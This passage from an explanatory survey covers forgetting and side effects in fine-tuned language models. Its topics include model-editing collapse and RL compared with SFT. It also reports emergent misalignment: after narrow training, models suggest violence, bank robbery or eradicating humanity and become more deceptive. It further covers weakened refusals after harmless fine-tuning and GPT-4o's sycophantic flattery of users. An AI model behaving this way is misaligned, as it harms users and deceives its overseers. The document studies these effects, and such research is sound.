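The net score for Llama 3.1 8B is misleading because its gains and losses almost cancelled. The researchers estimate that after instruction tuning, the model could no longer answer about a fifth of the questions it could answer before. The combined score also hid differences between subjects. In mathematics, the model gained answers to 19.3% of the questions and lost answers to 7.3%, while in culture it gained 3.9% and lost 25.3%. The culture category consists of only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about culture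 in general.

Harmon and colleagues describe most of the forgetting they found as low to moderate, and milder than earlier research had suggested. Earlier researchers often trained models on one task after another, whereas companies usually train on broad mixtures of data. The largest losses in the table followed training on narrow data, and training on several subjects together seemed to reduce forgetting. But the models also differed in starting point and training method, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results after large-scale reasoning training.

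The counts also depend on how a model formats its answers. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, and others gave a number when the test required a letter. The scoring program could count these questions as forgotten even if the model could still produce the right answer. Random sampling of each model's answers adds further error. INTELLECT-2, which the researchers suspect had barely changed during training, lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. Losses of 8% or more are well above that level, though smaller models may vary more from run to run.

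### Changes in behaviour

Multiple-choice tests also don't detect changes in how a model behaves. Thede and colleagues assembled 28 existing test sets to measure changes in what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and required formats. They fine-tuned seven models, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, on general data mixed with either legal or medical data.

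Thede and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model. On average, scores fell by 12.66% after SFT and by 2.43% after DPO. When they matched the learning rate, the amount of data and the mix of subjects, the fall after DPO was 2.71%. They think that comparing the model with its frozen copy limits the damage. They did not match the lengths of the updates, so DPO might have caused less forgetting by changing the weights less, by changing them in safer directions, or both.

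SFT on the legal mixture affected the three model families very differently. These figures are percentage changes in score.

| Ability or behaviour | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Covering the relevant information | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

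Scores for knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma. Llama's scores also fell by 29.4% in other languages and by 16.6% on keeping track of instructions over several turns of a conversation. After its legal training, the largest Qwen model gained 0.4% on a standard test of general knowledge and 0.7% on a standard test of following instructions, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%, a loss that the two standard tests alone would have missed.

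Not every decline is a loss of ability. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that shorter answers may suit a lawyer better. One of the largest changes they measured, a 54.9% fall for Gemma, was on prompts with the final question cut off. The score measured how often a model attempted a response instead of refusing, but refusing may be reasonable when the question is missing.

The percentages also exaggerate changes in low scores. A 4-point fall is a 5% decline from a score of 80 but a 20% decline from a score of 20. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly with Harmon and colleagues' losses, which are shares of all questions.

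More forgetting did not always lead to more learning. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, DPO improved five of the seven models more than SFT did. But SFT improved all seven more than DPO did on a medical test in which models classify passages as describing a cause or only a correlation.

Adding general training data did not reliably prevent these changes. Thede and colleagues tried replacing the legal mixture with general instructions and, separately, removing the general data from the mixture. Each change made some abilities suffer more and others less. OpenAI had more success with InstructGPT, for which it could mix in the original pretraining data. Thede and colleagues started with models whose makers had not disclosed all their training data, so the general data they used may have been a poor substitute for the original.

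### Model size

Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether larger models forget more. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that forgetting was more severe in larger models. They fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters on a series of instruction tasks and tested their knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. BLOOMZ, which uses the same general design as GPT-3, retained more than mT0, which has separate components for reading input and producing output. General instruction tuning also seemed to help models retain their abilities.

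A larger model may appear to forget more partly because it knew more to begin with. A small model that scores near 25% on a four-option test is doing no better than guessing, so its score can hardly fall. Harmon and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how much each model knew at the start. After instruction tuning, the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested, with 3 billion parameters, lost about 17% of what it had known, while the 32-billion-parameter model lost about 9%. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting in their seven models, except that smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly.

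These studies did not hold the size of the weight change constant across models. Luo and colleagues suggested that models with 70 billion parameters or more might need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. If so, a larger model could forget less even if it were just as sensitive as a smaller model to a change of the same size.

### Shortening an update after training

Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which engineers call model merging, shortens the update without changing its direction. This makes it a fairly direct test of whether the update's size matters. An equal average halves the update's length. If the original weights minimize the loss on the old task, the fine-tuned weights minimize the loss on the new task, and both losses are quadratic between them, the halved update does a quarter of the damage to the old task and keeps three quarters of the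 improvement on the new one.

Thede and colleagues tested several methods of merging an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on legal data with the original model. Giving more weight to the original consistently reduced forgetting, but also reduced legal performance. Their results support the idea that a shorter update in the same direction does less damage, although none of the methods avoided the trade-off.

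Harmon and colleagues had less success when they merged models after much heavier training. Mixing even a small share of the original weights into Qwen2.5 Coder made it perform worse. Similar mixtures with OpenThinker3 sometimes repeated words without answering the question. Only an earlier OpenThinker model improved overall, and only slightly. The researchers suspect that the weights had moved unusually far during training. The losses need not be close to quadratic over such a distance, and averaging the weights of two working models may not produce a working model.

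## Small or narrow updates with broad effects, 2023 to 2026

The losses in fine-tuned language models mostly followed long training on large data sets. But changing a single fact in a language model can leave it unable to write a sentence, and training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code can change its answers to questions unrelated to code. These interventions teach something narrow, but they may still move the weights a long way.

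### Rewriting one fact

Retraining a language model to correct one outdated fact is expensive, so researchers have developed model editing, which changes the relevant weights directly. A well-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one weight matrix $W$ as a memory. When the model reads a subject such as "Vanderbilt University", the matrix receives a list of activations $k$, called the key, and outputs $Wk$, which later layers use to retrieve facts about the subject. To move the university from Nashville to Toronto, ROME computes an output $v^*$ that would make the model answer "Toronto", then changes the matrix so that $k$ produces $v^*$. The simplest such change is

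$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k\cdot k}.$$

The added matrix has rank one and shifts the output for another key $k'$ by $(v^*-Wk)$ times $(k\cdot k')/(k\cdot k)$. A subject whose key doesn't overlap with $k$ therefore keeps its old output. French attributed forgetting in small networks to the same kind of overlap. ROME's full formula also uses statistics on typical keys to find a change that alters their outputs less.

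The length of this update is $\|v^*-Wk\|/\|k\|$, which has no upper limit, so a rank-one edit to a single fact can still move the weights a long way.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The edits came from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. At first almost every edit worked, but the models' answers about related subjects drifted, some earlier edits were lost, and scores on four language tests declined. Then, between about the 100th and 1,000th edit, a single edit wiped out most of the earlier ones and left the model unable to do any of the tests.

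These "disabling edits" ruined the model even when made first, without any damage from earlier edits. On average, a disabling edit moved the edited layer about 400 times as far as a normal one. GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits with MEMIT, a related method that spreads each edit over several layers. The edits that triggered this collapse did not ruin an untouched model. However, MEMIT's edits failed to change the fact more often.

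In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for destructive single edits by making each edit to a fresh copy of a model. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 1,000. The table gives their results for ROME on CounterFact. Its last column shows scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, before and after the worst edit.

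| Model | Edits that caused collapse | Perplexity before | Perplexity after worst edit | LAMBADA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68 | 179,838 | 45% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50 | 184,391 | 61% → 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 37 | 7,751 | 68% → 0.1% |

Collapse was rare, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J it mostly followed edits whose subject was a single common word at the start of the sentence. The usual test for side effects, locality, measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same, and it could miss collapse. One edit, which changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 6,275 but still got a perfect locality score. The Vanderbilt edit got the worst possible locality score, although it left perplexity at 68.

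How much an edit damages a model seems to depend heavily on how much it changes the weights. Yang and colleagues compared the most damaged Llama 2 model with one that had survived its edit, and found much larger weight changes in the damaged one. That is only one pair of models, but it agrees with the averages that Gupta and colleagues measured. 107 ordinary ROME edits in a row barely changed Llama 2's perplexity.

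*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that four editing methods all increased the norm (overall size) of the matrices they edited in GPT-2 XL, while the model's other matrices kept theirs. According to *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), a larger norm gives the edited layer more influence over the model's output, which helps the new fact prevail. Later editors limit this growth. ENCORE, introduced in the same paper, does this and also stops fitting each fact early to avoid overfitting. It made 10,000 edits in a row without lowering performance on other tasks. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) identifies a normalisation step that several recent editors share and studies how it keeps long sequences of edits stable.

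Collapse after a few edits therefore seems to result from flaws in the early methods, not to be an inevitable result of changing facts. ENCORE's success fits the view that large updates cause the damage, but ENCORE also reduces overfitting, so its success doesn't show how much update size matters on its own.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly and arguments for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when users in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class.

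Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other subject areas. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers, then tested each model on 44 prompts and counted the responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

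Training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every area, and more of it than training on insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not cause broad misalignment. In mixes of correct and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code answers, were wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, even though a reward carries much less information than a written example.

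These comparisons show that the content of the training data matters when the questions and the number of examples are the same, but they don't control for how far training moves the weights. A model that already tends to answer correctly will usually have a higher loss on wrong answers, so training on them may move its weights further.

### How a rank-one update can reach every answer

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest training that would produce emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's group tested models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and adapters as small as a rank-one LoRA on a single weight matrix. Turner's group also found that models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time, though these figures aren't specific to the rank-one adapter.

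If $h$ is the input to a weight matrix, a rank-one adapter adds

$$b\,(a\cdot h)$$

to its output, where $a$ and $b$ are lists of numbers that training adjusts. The output always shifts along the same direction, $b$, and $a$ determines how far it shifts for each input. A good edit to a single fact uses an $a$ that responds to one subject. If $a$ responds to something that all prompts have in common, the adapter shifts every answer in the same way.

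A simplified calculation shows why training might find the broad change first. Suppose each prompt's activations $h$ have two components of size 1, one shared by all prompts and one unique to that prompt, and all these components are perpendicular to each other. Training has to make $a\cdot h$ equal to 1 for 6,000 prompts. An $a$ of length 1 along the shared component does this, but it shifts the answers to all other prompts by the same amount. An $a$ that uses only the 6,000 individual components doesn't affect other prompts, but its length is $\sqrt{6000}$, or about 77. With $b$ fixed, gradient descent from zero ends almost exactly at the shorter solution.

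In this example, the update with the broad side effect is the shortest one that fits the training data, so a strict limit on length would rule out the harmless update and still allow the harmful one. In the two-weight network that had to learn a second task, the update that preserved the old task was also the longer one.

A low-rank update isn't necessarily short, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) follows the earlier rank-one set-up with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and sets LoRA's scaling factor $\alpha$ to 256. The standard LoRA formula multiplies the product of the adapter's two matrices by $\alpha$ divided by the rank, which is 256 in this case. For the paper's rank-32 adapters, which use an $\alpha$ of 64, it is only 2. The rank-one result therefore shows that changing one matrix along one direction can have broad effects, but it doesn't show that a short change is enough to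 produce them.

Wang and colleagues looked for such shared directions in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers and tested each by adding its direction to the model's activations. In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

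One suggested explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Training on wrong answers about cars or health would then strengthen a bad character, because doing so makes those answers more probable and lowers the training loss, but it would also strengthen the character's other behaviour. This could also explain why just rewarding wrong answers is enough to produce the broader behaviour, since the character is already in the model.

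Work by other groups supports parts of this account. Soligo and colleagues derived a direction from the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Removing that direction made several differently trained models less misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies such directions before any narrow fine-tuning and compares the effect of altering them with that of altering random directions. This is a stronger test than examining a model that is already misaligned, because fine-tuning can't have created directions that were found before it began.

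In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted activations on the training and test prompts in partly the same directions. When the researchers varied the learning schedule in one set-up, they found no strong run that fitted the narrow task as well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

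### How robust is the effect?

Several later experiments reproduced emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and tested each with 168 prompts outside its training subject. Between 26.8% and 34.5% of the answers were misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found rates between 16.67% and 35% across several models and subjects, while misalignment was rare after training on good answers. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger and those for refusal and empathy became weaker, although most of the features that changed were not obviously related to alignment.

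*Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce misalignment rates similar to the lower ones found with harmful data. In one model, 5.88% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after fine-tuning on scatological preferences, compared with 4.01% in an earlier experiment with deliberately insecure code. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that malicious content caused the change. Rates of around 30% are much harder to explain without such content when models trained on good answers give almost no misaligned answers.

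Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets with the same training settings, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on prompts outside the training subject. For 12 of the data sets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls changed very little. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after it, their measure of the shift is

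$$\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A model whose rate of deception rises from 50% to 70% has a shift of 0.4, because it has moved two-fifths of the way to the worst possible rate, 100%. The table shows average shifts for six of the models, along with changes in general abilities and in the share of answers that were coherent.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Ability, points | Coherent answers, points |
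|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Susceptibility varied widely and had no clear relationship with model size. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability rather than a change in disposition, but Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much ability and shifted much less. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be due to its unusual design, which meant that the LoRA adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and data set only once, so they can't tell how much results vary between runs.

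They also found that the original test, a set of eight open-ended questions, can miss changes. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Fine-tuned models with the same rate on the questions often differed considerably in which behaviours had changed. Wang and colleagues similarly found that models that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test but were more deceptive on others.

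Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on secure code.

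### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content could make models refuse less often. Domingues and colleagues note in their review of this research that small data sets and LoRA adapters can be enough to weaken refusals. The answers in instruction data usually fulfil the requests, so a fine-tuning loss may do nothing to preserve refusals.

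A model with weakened refusals complies with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model may offer harmful suggestions unprompted. The two problems can overlap. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse, and 7% of its answers were misaligned before any further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on some harmless data written by people raised this rate, up to threefold in the worst cases, mainly in areas where the model already behaved badly. The side effects therefore depend on the starting model as well as the data.

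### Two habits that reached users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days later.

OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably increased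 the effect.

Before release, the model's scores on OpenAI's standard test sets generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

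OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, but its account doesn't give the size of the weight changes, so the case can't show that a short update did the damage. One of the rewards also partly encouraged sycophancy, so it wasn't purely a side effect. The case is better evidence that a small change to the objective can alter a trait that affects conversations on almost any subject, while results on ability tests stay normal.

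A less serious case shows more clearly how a habit can spread beyond the situation in which training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per answer with that personality as without it.

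In 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI checked, the reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but as mentions of the creatures rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it suspects a loop in which rewarded answers from one stage of training became examples for another.

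OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never included the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions when GPT-5.5 is used in Codex, the company's programming tool.

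## Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared, 2025 to 2026

Reinforcement learning seems to damage a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, though it also has side effects, such as OpenAI's models' habit of mentioning goblins. Several groups reported the difference in 2025 and 2026 but disagreed about its cause. Some attributed it to reinforcement learning appearing to change few weights, others to it shifting the model's outputs only slightly, and others to it training on the model's own answers. Another group then replied that SFT doesn't have to cause much forgetting either if the learning rate is low enough.

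### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes preference methods such as DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of training with GRPO.

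The changed weights lay in nearly every matrix of the network, and the rank of the updates was more than 99% of the maximum. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The final weights matched those from the original runs to within 0.0001, and the models scored slightly higher on average. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might preserve abilities better than supervised fine-tuning because it changes far fewer weights.

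The source of the training answers mattered more than the type of training. SFT on correct answers sampled from the model itself left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to rounding in bfloat16, which keeps two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so if a training step adds 0.000001 to a weight, the result rounds back to the old value. A thousand such steps would move the weight by 0.001 in 32-bit arithmetic but wouldn't move it at all in bfloat16.

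The count of unchanged weights is therefore stronger evidence that most changes were small than that most weights played no part. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because many of the models came from other developers, who may have used different learning rates for SFT and reinforcement learning.

### The comparison in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues trained their own models to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a small chat model, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires calling software functions with the right inputs. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, which controls a simulated robot, to pick up a can.

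For reinforcement learning on the language tasks, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no penalty for moving away from the original model. SFT used the same prompts, with example answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and code, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

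Along the frontier for reinforcement learning, new-task accuracy rose while scores on older tasks hardly moved, whereas gains along the SFT frontier came with substantial forgetting. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small SFT gains came with a sharp drop in older abilities. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some older ability at moderate new-task accuracy but lost it quickly as accuracy rose further. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with better general abilities but showed the same trade-off after SFT on chemistry.

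The models also differed internally. Shenfeld and colleagues gave them random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the new tasks, and measured whether paragraphs with similar activations in the original model still had similar activations after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and one trained with SFT scored 0.56, although both had learned the new task about equally well.

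### What predicted forgetting

Reinforcement learning on a language model takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for predictors of forgetting in a much smaller network. They first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. In the digit task, which they called ParityMNIST, the network could name any digit of the same parity, so "0", "2" and "8" were all correct answers to an image of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

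Because each image has five correct labels, two networks can be equally accurate and still give very different answers. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. GRPO rewarded any label of the right parity. Varying the learning rate, schedule and stopping point produced about 500 results for each method.

Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a separate quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting for each possible predictor. The table gives the $R^2$ of each fit, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

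| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in output probability) | 0.80 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L2 norm weighted by Fisher importance for the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (the most the change can stretch any input) | 0.58 |
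| Weight change, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Change in activations, L2 norm | 0.55 |
| Change in activations, L1 norm | 0.52 |

The two KL divergences were clearly the best predictors, even though they used only new-task images. The Fisher-weighted distance, which resembles the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, used information about the old task and still did much worse. Some networks moved far without forgetting, and others forgot a lot after a small move. The two versions of SFT had different frontiers, but their points fell on the same curve when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence.

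The fit for KL divergence was weaker in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They say that none of the other measures tracked forgetting consistently in any of their experiments, but they give full figures only for the small network. The table also leaves out the ordinary update norm. The table is therefore strong evidence that output change predicted forgetting better than several weight measures in one small network, but weaker evidence about language models.

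KL divergence could predict forgetting without causing it, since longer or more aggressive training could increase both. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by changing the labels used for SFT. For each image, they found the label probabilities closest to the original network's own that allowed only correct labels, by discarding labels of the wrong parity and keeping the rest in their original proportions. SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels produced by a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

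These two experiments show that SFT can preserve a model's old abilities as well as reinforcement learning does if the example answers are close to what the model would already produce. They don't explain how a shift in outputs on one task damages performance on another, which Shenfeld and colleagues describe as an open question.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model

Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, correct answer A with probability 0.3 and correct answer B with probability 0.1. If reinforcement learning eliminates the wrong answer and keeps A and B in their old proportions, the probabilities become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence with the new model first is

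$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.3} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.1} = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92 \text{ nats},$$

the lowest value for any model that is always correct. SFT on a data set that always gives B as the answer pushes the probabilities towards 0, 0 and 1, where the divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. Both models are always right, but SFT has moved this one much further from the base model.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. They treat each round of training as two steps. The first discards the model's wrong answers, which gives the always-correct distribution closest to the current model. The second moves the model as close to that distribution as the network allows. Repeating the two steps leads to the always-correct distribution closest to the original model.

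The proof requires the second step to be exact, or its errors must add up to a finite total. It also assumes that the distributions the network can produce form an exponential family, which is mathematically convenient but generally not true of neural networks. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this and present the theorem as explaining a tendency.

Ordinary policy gradient training takes small steps, which affects the result even with three possible answers. Suppose answers A and B are correct, A starts out more probable, and the model has one adjustable score per answer, with a softmax converting the scores to probabilities. Each step then raises A's score more than B's, so A's lead keeps growing. By the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 0.01, A's is about 0.95 and B's is about 0.04.

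The theorem concerns the divergence with the new model first, but the best predictor in the small network was the divergence with the original model first. This second version is infinite if the new model never gives an answer that the original sometimes gave, so each model below still gives the wrong answer 1% of the time.

| Training | Wrong | A | B | KL(new‖base) | KL(base‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
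| Exact reweighting | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| Small policy gradient steps | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.02 | 2.20 |
| SFT on B alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 2.16 | 3.25 |

Both versions rank the three outcomes in the same order. If the probability left on the wrong answer is fixed, both are smallest when A and B keep their old proportions. The mismatch between theorem and experiment therefore doesn't matter in this example, though the two versions can disagree when a network can't represent every distribution.

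Small policy gradient steps miss the minimum but stay much closer to it than SFT on B does. SFT on A alone would also have stayed fairly close. In this account, the example answers determine where SFT ends up, so it can cause a small shift but has no tendency to avoid a large one.

### Wrong answers or the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in at least two ways that could reduce forgetting. It trains the model on its own answers, and it makes wrong answers less probable, whereas SFT doesn't use wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), Song Lai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai's group attributed this to training on wrong answers. In *Retaining by Doing* (2026), Howard Chen and colleagues instead attributed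 it to on-policy data, meaning the model's own answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by training on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other sources | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model, trains on the correct ones and ignores the rest. SimPO is a preference method like DPO, but it doesn't compare the model with a frozen copy. For SimPO, the researchers paired each SFT answer with a wrong answer from another model.

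1–0 Reinforce retained older abilities about as well as GRPO, and SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Both on-policy methods also reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the original model. Training on wrong answers was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for better retention in this experiment. The experiment covered only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, and SimPO differs from GRPO in its loss function as well as its data. The results are thus stronger evidence against Lai's explanation than for on-policy data as the only cause.

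1–0 Reinforce is effectively SFT on fresh samples of the model's own correct answers. An answer to which the model already assigns high probability produces a smaller gradient than an unlikely one, so training on it tends to change both the weights and the outputs less. This is consistent with an earlier finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that SFT on a model's own correct answers changed few weights.

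### The same training at a lower learning rate

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which applies the on-policy idea to a fixed set of example answers. The model first generates its own answer to a prompt. A slowly updated copy of the model, which is also given the example answer, then computes next-token probabilities at each position in the model's answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy. The method needs no reward function.

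Joshi and colleagues reran experiments in which SDFT or GRPO had appeared far better than SFT, changing only SFT's learning rate and batch size (the number of examples in each step). The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B on tool use, averaged over three runs. The score for older abilities is the average of six tests, including instruction following, which also has its own column.

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use, % | Older abilities, % | Instruction following, % |
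|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| SFT | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 |
| SFT | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 |

SFT with a lower learning rate and batch size gained 1.03 points less on tool use, which is one item on the 97-item test, but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. An engineer who looked only at the tool use score would have chosen the worse of the two SFT models.

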